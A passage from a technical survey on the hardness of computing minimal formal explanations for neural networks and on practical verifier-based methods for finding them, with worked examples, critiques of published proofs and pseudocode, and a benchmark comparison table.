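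Trained neural networks may have some equally useful structure. Redundancy is one candidate, because a search is more likely to succeed when many circuits produce the same behaviour, although those circuits are then competing explanations. Adolfi and colleagues add that, even if such structure exists, researchers will have to describe it before they can design algorithms that use it and provide guarantees.

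## Choosing a weaker request that can be answered

When the smallest explanation is too hard to find, for most kinds of explanation no fast method can guarantee one that is nearly as small on every network. Closeness to the smallest size is usually measured by the *approximation ratio*, the size of the explanation found divided by the size of the smallest one. Getting a guarantee from a fast method therefore requires weakening the request in some other way. One can ask for a circuit with one component known to be essential, for features that determine predictions on average over a dataset, or for a method that may fail on a small share of inputs.

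### Ratios that no fast method can promise

The set of all $n$ features is always a sufficient reason, so returning it gives a ratio of at most $n$ whenever the smallest reason has at least one feature. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) consider explanations that must keep the prediction fixed with a given probability, such as 0.9. They prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a much better ratio for these explanations. The result rules out a ratio of $n^{1-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha$ above 0.

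Their proof builds networks whose smallest explanation is either small or enormous. For example, given a formula with 20 variables, the network could output 1 if either the formula is true or a million extra features all equal 1. Every feature of the input to be explained equals 1. Each variable of the formula is the AND of eight features, so holding those eight at 1 makes the variable true, and leaving them free makes it almost certainly false.

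If some setting makes the formula true, we can hold the features of the variables that are true in that setting. That takes at most 160 features and keeps the output at 1 with probability above 0.9. If no setting makes it true, only the extra features can produce a 1, and an explanation has to hold all million of them. A method guaranteed to stay within 6,000 times the smallest possible size would return at most 960,000 features when the formula can be true and at least a million when it can't. Its answer would therefore tell us whether the formula can be true, which is NP-hard to decide. The same construction works for any number of variables, and adding extra features widens the gap.

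Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, prove similar limits for two other kinds of sufficient reason. A *baseline* sufficient reason only has to keep the prediction fixed when the remaining features take one specified set of values, such as a black background. Checking a candidate takes a single run of the network, but achieving a ratio of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ is still NP-hard for every $\epsilon > 0$. A *robust* sufficient reason must keep the prediction fixed however the remaining features change, as long as the input stays within a set distance of $x$. Achieving a ratio of $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$ is then $\Sigma_2^p$-hard, so as far as anyone knows, a single run of a SAT solver is not enough. The theorem does not cover ratios between $\sqrt n$ and $n$. They add that these limits do not directly apply to the running time of heuristics, which do not guarantee a ratio.

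For circuits, Adolfi and colleagues rule out several other kinds of guarantee. An additive guarantee would keep the circuit within a fixed number of components of the smallest. A multiplicative scheme would bring the circuit's size within any chosen ratio above 1 of the smallest, with ratios closer to 1 taking more computing time. They also consider three probabilistic guarantees: a fast method that is wrong in only a few cases, one that is right with high probability in every case, and one that is always right and usually fast.

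For sufficient circuits, Adolfi and colleagues' result on multiplicative schemes rules out fast methods that guarantee ratios arbitrarily close to 1, but it leaves open whether a fast method could guarantee a ratio of 2. In the networks they use for the proof, every valid circuit must contain more than half of all the neurons, so returning the whole network already gives a ratio below 2.

A related limit applies to verifiers, many of which compute lower and upper bounds on a network's output. In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) study the problem of finding a network's lowest and highest outputs, each to within an error $\delta$, when the output lies between 0 and 1. If $\delta$ is at least one half, answering one half for both is always accurate enough. For any smaller $\delta$, the problem is both NP-hard and coNP-hard.

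The proof again relies on a gap, converting a formula into a network whose highest output is above $\tfrac12+\delta$ if the formula is satisfiable and at most $\tfrac12-\delta$ otherwise. So unless P equals NP, any fast method that always gives correct bounds must sometimes give bounds that are loose by more than 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The looseness of the limits depends on the network as well as on the function it computes. Wang and colleagues prove that any continuous function on a bounded region can be closely approximated by a network for which even the simplest limits, computed layer by layer, are nearly exact. But their construction takes exponential time, and their hardness theorem implies that no efficient construction exists unless P equals NP.

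### A promise in advance and a bound afterwards

All of these theorems are about promises made before anyone has seen the network. Write $\mathrm{OPT}(f,x)$ for the size of the smallest explanation of network $f$ at input $x$. A promise in advance is a method $A$ and a ratio $r$ such that

$$|A(f,x)| \le r\cdot \mathrm{OPT}(f,x)\quad\text{for every } f \text{ and } x.$$

A bound computed after an explanation is found applies to one network and one input, and consists of two numbers with $L \le \mathrm{OPT}(f,x) \le U$. Suppose a tool finds a valid explanation of one scanned digit with 60 pixels, and a separate argument proves that no valid explanation has fewer than 40. The explanation is then at most 1.5 times the smallest possible size. This does not contradict any inapproximability theorem, and the factor of 1.5 holds even if the tool is a heuristic with no guarantee. The lower bound can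 come from contrastive sets, for example, because every sufficient reason must include at least one feature from each of them.

The theorems limit how often this will work. A fast procedure that always produced $U$ and $L$ with $U/L$ at most $r$ would guarantee that ratio in advance, which the theorems rule out. Every fast procedure must therefore produce a poor ratio, or none, on some networks. But the user does learn the ratio for the network at hand, so they can rely on a result of $U = 60$ and $L = 40$, and they know that $U = 60$ and $L = 2$ leaves the question open.

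The same applies to output ranges. Suppose a verifier proves that an output never exceeds 0.62, and running the network on some input gives 0.58. The bound is then at most 0.04 too high for this network, regardless of the results for the networks in the proof by Wang and colleagues.

Theorems with ratios such as $n^{1-\alpha}$ describe what happens as $n$ grows, over all networks of each size, so the ratio doesn't predict what happens at a particular $n$. For any single network and input, the smallest explanation is one fixed set, and a program that prints that set is fast and exact, but finding that program is hard.

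### Settling for one essential component

Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes very few tests. Such a circuit is valid and has at least one component known to be essential to it. Removing the network's components one by one, in any order, gives a chain of nested circuits that starts with the whole network, which is valid, and ends with the empty circuit, which is invalid for any behaviour that needs explaining. Somewhere along the chain, a valid circuit must be followed directly by an invalid one, and the component removed at that point is essential to the valid circuit.

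Binary search finds a point in the chain where a valid circuit is followed by an invalid one. It tests the circuit halfway along the chain, then continues with the later half if that circuit is valid and the earlier half if it is not. The remaining stretch always starts with a valid circuit and ends with an invalid one. With 1,024 components, ten tests are enough, because halving 1,024 ten times gives 1. Trying to delete each component in turn takes 1,024 tests. At five minutes per test, that is about 85 hours, compared with 50 minutes for binary search.

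The search works for circuits because it does not need the validity test to be monotone, but it gives no guarantee about the size of the circuit it returns. In the six-node network of Hadad and colleagues, which computes $x_2$, suppose we remove $v_6$ first, then $v_5$, and so on down to $v_1$. The search first finds that $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ is valid, then that $\{v_1,v_2\}$ is not, so it returns $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ with $v_3$ as the essential node. It never tests the smallest circuit, $\{v_1\}$, which is two removals further along the chain.

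Removing the components in order from $v_1$ to $v_6$ gives a worse result. The search tests $\{v_4,v_5,v_6\}$ and then $\{v_2,\dots,v_6\}$. Both output 0, so it returns the whole network. This answer is correct, because $v_1$ is essential to the whole network, but it excludes no components. The result therefore depends heavily on the order of removal. It is sensible to start with the components that some heuristic rates as least important, although this doesn't strengthen the guarantee.

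Binary search reduces the number of tests but doesn't make each test easier. Each test runs the circuit on every input if the claim covers a finite list, or calls a verifier if it covers a continuous domain. As with features, counting an "unknown" answer as invalid keeps the final circuit valid but doesn't prove that the component is essential.

### Averaging over a dataset

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues keep the interest in small explanations but stop asking about individual predictions. They look for features that settle the prediction on average over a distribution of inputs, which in practice is usually a fixed dataset $D$. They score a set of features $S$ with one of two *value functions*:

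$$v_{\text{suff}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\Pr_{z}(f(z)=f(x)\mid z_S=x_S)\bigr],$$
$$v_{\text{con}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\Pr_{z}(f(z)\neq f(x)\mid z_{\bar S}=x_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The set $S$ is an explanation if its value reaches a chosen threshold $\delta$. On a dataset, $v_{\text{suff}}(S)$ is the probability that the network puts two rows in the same class, where the first row is drawn at random and the second is drawn at random from the rows that match it on $S$ (possibly the same row again). For $v_{\text{con}}(S)$, the second row matches the first on the features outside $S$, and the value is the probability that the classes differ, so $v_{\text{con}}(S) = 1 - v_{\text{suff}}(\bar S)$.

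For a single prediction, holding one more feature can make the prediction less certain. Averaging removes this problem. If a group contains classes in proportions $p_1, p_2, \dots$, two random draws agree with probability $p_1^2+p_2^2+\dots$. Holding another feature splits the group, and the average of the squares in the parts is never less than the square of the average. With two classes and a binary feature $t$, the increase is the average over groups of

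$$2\,P_1P_0\,(g_1-g_0)^2,$$

where $P_1$ and $P_0$ are the shares of the group with $t=1$ and $t=0$, and $g_1$ and $g_0$ are the fractions of those two parts that the network assigns to class 1. A square can't be negative, so both value functions are monotone, for any model and any distribution.

The four-feature function of Marques-Silva and Huang shows how the averaging works. It outputs 1 if $x_1=0$ and exactly one of the other features is 1. Holding feature 1 fixed lowers the probability of keeping the output by $3/16$ at five of the 16 inputs, including $(0,0,0,0)$, and raises it by $3/16$ at the other eleven. The equally weighted average over all inputs therefore rises from 0.695 to 0.766.

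Monotonicity guarantees that a simple deletion method returns a subset-minimal set of features. The method starts with all the features, repeatedly removes the one whose removal lowers the value least, and stops when any further removal would take the value below $\delta$. On a dataset, each evaluation compares pairs of rows, so the method takes polynomial time for any model that makes predictions in polynomial time, including large neural networks. For decision trees with independent features, Bassan and colleagues compute $v_{\text{suff}}$ exactly over all possible inputs by going through pairs of leaves. By contrast, finding a subset-minimal probabilistic reason for a single prediction of a decision tree is NP-hard.

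A function can have many subset-minimal answers. For a majority vote among 21 equally likely binary features, there is a $\delta$ for which every set of 11 features is subset-minimal, and there are 352,716 such sets. A subset-minimal answer also isn't guaranteed to be small. In the four-feature function with $\delta = 0.75$, removing any one of the four features first lowers the value to 0.8125. If the method removes feature 1, it stops at $\{2,3,4\}$, because removing any of these would lower the value to 0.719, below $\delta$. Feature 1 alone has the value 0.766, so the answer is three times the smallest size.

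### How close greedy methods get to the smallest set

Bounding the size requires more structure, which Bassan and colleagues obtain by assuming that the features are statistically independent. Then $v_{\text{con}}$ is *submodular*, meaning that the amount a given feature adds never increases as the set it joins grows, while $v_{\text{suff}}$ is *supermodular*, meaning that this amount never decreases. In the four-feature function, holding feature 2 raises $v_{\text{suff}}$ by 0.008 if no other feature is held and by 0.188 if all the others are.

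Greedy addition starts with no features and keeps adding the one that raises the value most, until the value reaches $\delta$. Suppose the smallest contrastive set has $k$ features. Adding all $k$ at once would close the remaining gap to $\delta$, so by submodularity at least one of them alone closes at least $1/k$ of it. Each greedy step therefore leaves at most $1-1/k$ of the gap. With independent features, the values on a dataset are multiples of $1/|D|^2$, so the gap must close after about $2k\ln|D|$ steps. The greedy set is therefore at most about $2\ln|D|$ times as large as the smallest one, or about 14 times for a thousand rows.

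Submodularity also makes it easy to bound the result afterwards, because a set of $k$ features can't have a higher value than the sum of the $k$ largest single-feature values. In the four-feature function, each feature alone has $v_{\text{con}} = 0.1875$, so no single feature is enough at $\delta = 0.28$. Greedy addition finds $\{1,2\}$, with value 0.281, which is therefore provably a smallest set. The theorem alone would have given a much weaker guarantee.

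The printed pseudocode for these methods contains two errors. The deletion method stops as soon as the worst possible removal would bring the set below $\delta$, even if another removal would not. The addition method stops one step early and returns a set that has not reached $\delta$. Both errors are easy to fix, and the proof for deletion uses the correct stopping rule.

The guarantee for sufficient sets has a more serious problem. Bassan and colleagues state that greedy addition achieves a ratio of the order of

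$$\frac{1}{1-\kappa} + \ln\frac{v([n])}{\min_i v(\{i\})},\qquad \kappa = 1-\min_i \frac{v([n])-v([n]\setminus\{i\})}{v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)},$$

where $v$ is $v_{\text{suff}}$. The quantity $\kappa$ is called the *curvature*, and it compares what a feature adds when it comes last with what it adds when it comes first. If features are worth little alone and a lot together, greedy addition has nothing to guide it, and a correct guarantee should become weak.

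Consider a network with 105 independent binary features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Two are switches, 101 are voters, and the other two are $x_1$ and $x_2$. If both switches are on, the network outputs the majority vote of the voters. Otherwise it outputs $x_1 \oplus x_2$. Holding $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives a value of 0.78, so two features are enough at $\delta=0.75$. But $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone adds nothing, while each voter adds about 0.0002. Greedy addition therefore adds all the voters and both switches first, which together reach only 0.625, and then adds $x_1$ and $x_2$, so it returns all 105 features. The deletion method removes the voters and switches and returns only $x_1$ and $x_2$.

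In this example, $v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)$ is 0 for $x_1$, so the formula is undefined. Bassan and colleagues say that removing redundant features prevents this, but $x_1$ is not redundant. Making $x_1$ and $x_2$ very slightly more likely to be 1 than 0 avoids the zeros, and greedy addition still returns every feature. The printed formula then gives a tiny ratio, because supermodularity keeps its first term at or below 1 and the logarithm is at most 0.7 with two classes. Adding more voters makes the true ratio arbitrarily large, so multiplying the formula by a constant can't correct it. The fraction in $\kappa$ is probably upside down. Inverting it would make the first term enormous for this network, as it should be. Whether or not the fraction is inverted, users shouldn't rely on a constant ratio for sufficient sets.

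### What independence and the dataset cost

Features in real data are rarely independent. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and income is correlated with age. In a small example from Bassan and colleagues, a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but the two features usually agree. Holding $x_2$ alone raises $v_{\text{suff}}$ from 0.52 to 0.60, because $x_2$ helps to predict $x_1$. Once $x_1$ is held, adding $x_2$ contributes nothing. This violates supermodularity, which the ratio depends on.

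The assumption is even more demanding on a finite dataset, because exact independence requires every combination of the feature values that occur to appear in the data. With 20 binary features that each take both values, the dataset needs at least $2^{20}$ rows, or 1,048,576. The bound $2\ln|D|$ is then at least 27.7, which is worse than the ratio of 20 guaranteed by returning all 20 features. The logarithmic bound is therefore not useful for binary features in exactly the case where the proof applies. Greedy addition may still do well on a given dataset, but a user would have to show that with a bound computed afterwards.

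Bassan and colleagues also state that, without independence, no fast method for contrastive sets can guarantee a ratio slightly below $\ln|D|$, under an assumption somewhat stronger than P $\neq$ NP. Their proof translates from set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain enough elements. But in the dataset they construct, a group of features scores one point for each given set that lies entirely inside it. This is a different problem, so the proof as written does not establish the limit.

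The monotonicity result does not require independence, and the subset-minimal guarantee holds on any dataset. But the guarantee is narrow, because the definition compares only rows already in the dataset and the network never receives a new input. Two networks with the same outputs on the dataset therefore get the same explanation, however much their outputs differ on other inputs.

An extreme case is a dataset of loan applications with a column of account numbers. Each number appears in only one row, so when that column is held fixed, each row is compared only with itself. The account number alone therefore reaches the perfect value of 1, even if the network ignores it. Any measurement precise enough to differ in every row has the same effect. Users can avoid this by leaving out identifiers and grouping measurements into broad bands.

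Another remedy is to build mixed inputs, taking the features in $S$ from one row and the rest from another, and run the network on them. This tests what the network actually uses, but it gives up monotonicity, so holding more features can lower the value. For example, suppose the dataset contains only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the network computes $x_1\oplus x_2$. Both rows give 0, so the value of holding no features is 1. Holding feature 1 creates the mixtures $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, which give 1, so the value drops to one half.

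This also weakens the contrast that Bassan and colleagues draw between averaged explanations, which are easy to find, and individual ones, which are hard to find. Their hardness proof for neural networks on datasets uses mixed inputs, while their fast algorithm compares existing rows. They also say that no bounded ratio is possible for individual predictions. They are right about contrastive sets, because even deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. But for sufficient reasons, they overlook the full set of features, which always gives a ratio of $n$, as Macdonald and colleagues note.

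An average can also hide poor results for some individuals. If $v_{\text{suff}}(S)=0.95$, up to one row in ten can have an individual probability of 0.5 or less. Someone who was refused a loan learns little from such an explanation. The explanation is better suited to an auditor who wants to know which recorded fields are enough to predict a system's past decisions, because the value function measures how well they do so.

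### Most inputs instead of every input

Someone who needs explanations of individual predictions can instead accept that the method will fail on some of them. In 2021, Blanc, Lange and Tan, in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, gave an efficient algorithm of this kind for any model with binary features. It needs only the ability to run the model. For at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of all inputs, it returns a set of features that keeps the prediction fixed with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ when the others are random. (Here $\delta$ is the share of failures, not a threshold.)

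The guaranteed size of the explanation depends on $C(f)$, the size of the smallest sufficient reason averaged over all inputs. Both this guaranteed size and the running time are polynomial in $C(f)$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. The running time also depends on the number of features, but the size does not. For the four-feature function, eight inputs need one feature, four need two, one needs three and three need all four, so $C(f) = 31/16$, or about 1.9.

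Blanc and colleagues point out that the algorithm avoids the hardness theorems in two ways. It may fail on some inputs, and it compares the size of its explanation with the average for the model rather than with the smallest for the given input. An input that has a one-feature explanation may therefore get a much longer one if most other inputs need many features.

The idea is to follow one path through a decision tree without building the whole tree. The features checked along the path to a leaf explain the tree's output. A tree that imitates a neural network may be far too large to write down, but a single path can still be short. Clifford Smyth proved that some tree of depth $O(C(f)^2/\varepsilon^9)$ agrees with the model on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, so a shallow tree exists whenever $C(f)$ is small.

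At each step, the algorithm picks the feature that, once known, makes the output most stable when some of the remaining features change at random. This rule can detect features that simple greedy addition misses. In $x_1\oplus x_2$, knowing $x_1$ alone doesn't help predict the output. But if each unknown feature flips with probability 5 per cent, the output changes 9.5 per cent of the time when both are unknown and only 5 per cent of the time once $x_1$ is fixed. Blanc and colleagues contrast this with Anchors, a well-known greedy heuristic, which they say returns a constant fraction of all the features on some easily constructed models with $C(f)=2$.

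When the path reaches a leaf, the algorithm draws random inputs that share the chosen features and checks how often the prediction stays the same. If the prediction changes too often, the algorithm reports that it found no explanation. Sampling error can make this check give the wrong result, with a small probability that the user sets.

The guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, the tree may disagree with the model on at most 0.5 per cent of inputs, and Smyth's bound on its depth contains the factor $200^9$, about $5\times10^{20}$. No real network has that many input features, so the bound does not guarantee an explanation smaller than the full set of features, although the algorithm may do much better than its bound.

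The other reason is that "most inputs" counts every possible binary input equally. Nearly all possible black-and-white images with 784 pixels look like random static, so every recognisable digit could belong to the small share of inputs on which the algorithm is allowed to fail.

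## Proving that some input features are enough for a prediction

A verifier can be used to prove that a set of features is a sufficient reason for the network's prediction on a particular image. The proof normally covers a small domain, in which each free feature may move by at most a *perturbation radius* $\epsilon$ from its value in $x$. Even within this domain, the feature sets that heuristic methods select are often not sufficient. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) tested two popular sampling methods, Anchors and SIS, on images from the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (traffic signs) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). At best, a quarter of the feature sets were sufficient. On CIFAR-10, 3 per cent of the sets from Anchors were sufficient and none of those from SIS were.

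### How a verifier reaches a proof

Verifiers start with *bound propagation*, which carries lower and upper limits through the layers to enclose the output. Bassan and colleagues illustrate the simplest version with a network that has three features between 0 and 1, three hidden neurons and a score for each of two classes:

$$h_1 = 2x_1+2x_2+x_3,\qquad h_3 = x_1+x_2+5x_3,$$
$$\text{class 1: } 2h_1+h_2+h_3,\qquad \text{class 2: } h_1+h_2+5h_3+10.$$

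The neuron $h_2$ adds the same amount to both scores and stays within the same limits as $h_1$ below. All weights are positive, so the ReLU never cuts a value off at 0. At the input $(0,1,1)$, the scores are 15 and 46, and the network predicts class 2.

To test whether features 2 and 3 are enough, we hold them at 1 and let feature 1 vary from 0 to 1. Then $h_1$ lies between $0+2+1=3$ and $2+2+1=5$, $h_2$ has the same bounds, and $h_3$ lies between 6 and 7. The score for class 1 is therefore at least $2\cdot3+3+6=15$ and at most $2\cdot5+5+7=22$, while the score for class 2 lies between 46 and 55. Class 2 always scores higher, so $\{2,3\}$ is a sufficient reason.

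These *interval bounds* take little compute but are loose. If all three features vary, the bounds are 0 to 22 for class 1 and 10 to 55 for class 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove which class scores higher. But class 1 reaches 22 only when every feature is 1, and class 2 falls to 10 only when every feature is 0, so the two can't happen together.

*Linear bounds* avoid this by keeping each limit as a formula in the input features. Here the difference between the two scores is

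$$10 - h_1 + 4h_3 = 10+2x_1+2x_2+19x_3,$$

which is at least 10 everywhere. The network predicts class 2 whatever the input, and the empty set is a sufficient reason.

In most networks, some neurons receive an input $t$ that can be negative or positive. If $t$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, the verifier encloses the bent relu function between two straight lines,

$$\alpha t \;\le\; \mathrm{relu}(t) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(t-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1,$$

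and substitutes these lines layer by layer until only the input features remain. CROWN is a widely used method of this kind.

The straight lines lose some information too. Suppose the predicted class leads by $0.1+\mathrm{relu}(t)-\mathrm{relu}(t)$, where two neurons compute the same thing and $t$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. The lead is always $0.1$, but interval bounds only show that it is at least $-0.9$, and the best linear bounds only show that it is at least $-0.4$.

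Splitting the problem into two cases gives a proof. If $t\ge0$, both neurons output $t$, and if $t<0$, both output 0, so the lead is exactly 0.1 in each case. Verifiers automate this with *branch and bound*. They compute bounds, split any unproved case on the sign of one neuron's input, and repeat until every case is proved. Meanwhile, a local search looks for a counterexample by nudging the input towards a different prediction. The method is complete for relu networks, apart from rounding errors, but 20 undecided neurons can produce about a million cases. Users therefore set a time limit, after which the verifier returns "unknown".

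### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard way to find a small sufficient reason is to start with all features fixed and try to free them in turn:

1. Take the next feature in some chosen order.
2. Ask the verifier whether the prediction stays the same when this feature and all those already free vary within the radius.
3. If the verifier proves that it does, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again and keep it in the explanation.

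This takes one query per feature, or 784 for an MNIST digit and 1,024 for a 32-by-32-pixel photograph. Every change is proved to keep the set sufficient, so the user can stop at any time.

If the verifier is complete, the procedure keeps a feature only after finding a counterexample. Because the test for sufficient reasons is monotone, freeing more features later can't make that feature removable, so the final set is subset-minimal.

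This argument fails with an incomplete verifier, as the small network shows. Using interval bounds, the procedure frees feature 1 and then feature 2, because the scores stay within 8 to 22 and 37 to 55. It can't free feature 3, so it returns $\{3\}$. This set is minimal only relative to interval bounds, since the linear bound above shows that no feature needs fixing. Bassan and colleagues nevertheless present it as a minimal explanation of the original network.

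The order in which the algorithm tries to free features affects which explanation it finds, even with a complete verifier. Suppose feature 1 alone guarantees a prediction, and so do features 2 and 3 together. Trying to free feature 1 first leads to $\{2,3\}$, while trying feature 2 first leads to $\{1\}$. Both sets are subset-minimal. On MNIST, Bassan and colleagues obtained explanations averaging 231 pixels when they went through the image in its stored order, and 153 when they started with the pixels to which the network was least sensitive.

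Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, use bound propagation to choose the order in which to try freeing features. They compute a lower bound on the predicted class's score when each feature varies alone, then start with the features that have the highest bounds, since varying those seems least likely to change the prediction. On a convolutional network for GTSRB, this reduced the average explanation from 569 pixels to 356. The order is a heuristic, because a feature that can't change the prediction alone may still do so when other features also vary.

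### What a timeout leaves unproved

Wu and colleagues keep a feature whenever its query ends in "unknown", so the explanation stays sufficient but may contain features that nobody has shown to matter.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) computed explanations for three MNIST images and three CIFAR-10 images, using a seven-layer network with about 230,000 ReLU units that was trained to make its robustness easier to prove. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, each MNIST image took about four hours and the explanation had 452 pixels on average. Each CIFAR-10 image took seven hours, and the average explanation had 731 pixels. The verifier found no counterexample in any of these runs, so the sets are provably sufficient but there is no evidence that any of their pixels is necessary.

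Dolcetti and Urban propose reporting this openly. Their *verifier-optimal* explanation divides the features into three groups:

- **Invariants:** the verifier proves that these can all vary together without changing the prediction, and it can't prove this if any other feature joins them.
- **Unknowns:** the verifier reaches no conclusion when these vary together with the invariants.
- **Counterfactuals:** the verifier finds a counterexample when any one of these varies together with the invariants and unknowns.

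The unknowns and counterfactuals together form the sufficient reason. A complete verifier leaves no unknowns, so the definition reduces to the usual subset-minimal explanation.

The main practical change is that unknown features stay free in later queries. This gives the search a larger space in which to find counterexamples, and a query can stop as soon as it finds one. With this change, the average MNIST explanation on the large network had 207 counterfactual pixels and 249 unknown ones, and took 74 minutes to compute. Its total size barely changed.

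However, it is easy to read too much into the word "counterfactual". In the ordinary procedure, a counterexample shows that a feature is essential to the final set. Here, the counterexample may also change unknown features, and those changes alone might flip the prediction. A quick check is to restore the feature's original value in the counterexample and run the network again. If the original prediction returns, the feature made a difference in that counterexample.

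The method also misses some easy improvements. In Dolcetti and Urban's example with nine features, the verifier times out on feature 5, which is then marked unknown. The verifier later proves that features 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 can all vary together, but the example still lists feature 5 as unknown, contrary to the first condition of their definition. After any successful proof, the algorithm could move all the unknown features to the invariants without another query. This may rarely matter in practice, because a verifier that times out on one query is unlikely to succeed on a harder one.

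### Asking fewer questions

Wu and colleagues' system, VeriX+, tries to free whole batches of features at once. If the verifier proves that half of the image can vary, a single query replaces hundreds. If not, VeriX+ splits the batch in two and tries again. With a complete verifier, the result is the same as freeing features one at a time in the same order. In the best case, two queries are enough. If every feature is essential, their formula gives 1,295 queries for 784 features, more than testing them one by one would take. Batches therefore help most when the explanation is small.

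VeriX+ also saves time within each query. To prove that a digit stays classified as a 7, the verifier must show that 7 scores higher than each of the other nine classes. VeriX+ starts with the highest-scoring of those nine, because that check is the most likely to fail and a failure makes the rest unnecessary. On the convolutional MNIST network, these changes and the better feature order reduced the average time from 439 seconds to 42.

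Another version of VeriX+ adapts an algorithm called QuickXplain, which tries to free each half of a batch before dividing either. This version takes longer than the simpler search on most of the networks, and its explanations are usually less than one pixel smaller.

Wu and colleagues also explain the predictions of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Each explanation is a set of tokens (words or parts of words) that, when fixed, guarantees the same classification under small changes to the numerical representations of the other tokens. The explanations averaged 15 tokens, excluding those with 50 or more. The researchers note that the method does not yet scale to large language models.

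FaVeX, the algorithm of Dolcetti and Urban, starts by testing features in batches but switches permanently to single features once the verifier fails on a batch. They found that large batches of removable features are rare after that point. Consecutive queries are very similar, so FaVeX reuses work from one to the next. It can start from the cases that branch and bound created for the previous query. It also starts its search for a counterexample from the most promising input found so far and varies only the new feature. On a GTSRB network with 20 hidden neurons, FaVeX took 26 seconds on average, compared with 345 for batches alone and 518 for single features alone. All three methods produced explanations of the same average size.

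### Making each question easier

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation each query needs by merging neurons that behave similarly. The merged network outputs a range guaranteed to contain the original network's output, so any set of features sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original.

In the small network with features 2 and 3 fixed, the three hidden neurons all have values between 3 and 7. Treating them as one neuron with that range gives scores of 12 to 28 for class 1 and 31 to 59 for class 2, which still proves the prediction. With only feature 3 fixed, the shared range is 1 to 7, and the scores become 4 to 28 and 17 to 59. These overlap, so the method refines the network by separating the third neuron again. This narrows the scores to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves the prediction.

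This simplified merging works because all the weights are positive. If two neurons had output weights of 1 and $-1$, adding the weights would give 0, and any difference between the neurons would be lost. The actual method deletes the merged neurons and adds the range of their combined effect to the next layer, which is always sound.

The full procedure starts with 10 per cent of the neurons. If it finds an apparent counterexample, it tests the counterexample on the original network. If the counterexample is real, the feature stays in the explanation. Otherwise, the procedure restores another 10 per cent of the neurons and tries again. On GTSRB, an average query took 1.9 seconds with 10 per cent of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90 per cent.

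With a time limit of 100 seconds per MNIST image, explanations averaged 204 pixels with merging and 409 without it. The gap reflects how far each procedure got in that time, since both would eventually reach the same set if they used the same order and a complete verifier. The experiments instead use a tool that encloses the network's possible outputs, so some of the remaining features may still be unnecessary.

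### Freeing features on a budget

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, uses linear bounds to free many features without asking about them in any fixed order. Let $c$ be the predicted class and $i$ a rival. If the features in a set $A$ vary, the rival's lead satisfies

$$f_i - f_c \;\le\; b_i+\sum_{j\in A}c_{ij},$$

where $b_i$ bounds the lead at the original input and $c_{ij}$ is the most that feature $j$ can add to the bound. As long as the right-hand side stays at or below 0 for every rival, the features in $A$ can all vary. The amount $-b_i$ therefore acts as a budget.

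Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with budgets of 10 and 20 for two rivals. Freeing feature 1 uses 2 of the first budget and 8 of the second, feature 2 uses 7 and 4, and feature 3 uses 3 and 3. Any one feature can be freed alone, but freeing all three would use 12 of the first budget, which is only 10. FAME picks the feature whose largest share of any budget is smallest, so it frees feature 3, then feature 1, and leaves feature 2 fixed.

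Bounds computed with every feature free to vary are often too loose. FAME therefore computes them for inputs in which at most $m$ features differ from the original, and uses them to free at most $m$ features. It tries different values of $m$, keeps the largest set it can free, then recomputes the bounds and repeats. The published pseudocode checks the limit before adding a feature, so it can free $m+1$ features using bounds that cover only $m$. An implementation has to correct this error to be sound.

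On the convolutional MNIST network, FAME's explanations averaged 122 pixels and took 5.6 seconds, compared with 160 pixels and 57 seconds for VeriX+ on the same computer. FAME's explanations are minimal only relative to its linear bounds. Running VeriX+ afterwards reduced the average to 114 pixels but raised the total time to 34 seconds. The eight-pixel difference indicates how many more pixels could be removed than FAME's bounds could prove unnecessary.

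On the fully connected GTSRB network, FAME's explanations are larger than those of VeriX+, at 333 pixels against 313, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe them as consistently smaller. A final run of VeriX+ hardly helps there, because it can only remove features from the set FAME has already chosen and can't switch to a smaller set that includes other features.

FAME was also run on ResNet-2B, a deeper CIFAR-10 network on which VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. A single round freed about 5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed an average of 476 in about 32 minutes, so recomputing the bounds is essential for this network. However, the reported average for the full pipeline is only 241, even though the pipeline adds a step that can only free more pixels. The two averages can't both be right for the same images, so the size of these explanations is uncertain.

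### Comparing the results

The table gives averages per image. In each pair, the first number is for the baseline in the same paper and the second is for the faster method.

| Method and images | Network | Radius | Pixels kept | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX+, MNIST (Wu and colleagues) | 20 hidden neurons | 0.05 | 187 → 180 | 92 → 28 |
| VeriX+, GTSRB | small convolutional | 0.01 | 569 → 356 | 1,898 → 251 |
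| VeriX+, CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 0.01 | 665 → 554 | 1,617 → 371 |
| Merging, MNIST (Bassan and colleagues) | 1,400 hidden neurons | 0.01 | 409 → 204 after 100 s | 208 → 122 |
| Merging, GTSRB | convolutional | 0.01 | 502 → 231 after 10,000 s | 23,504 → 10,235 |
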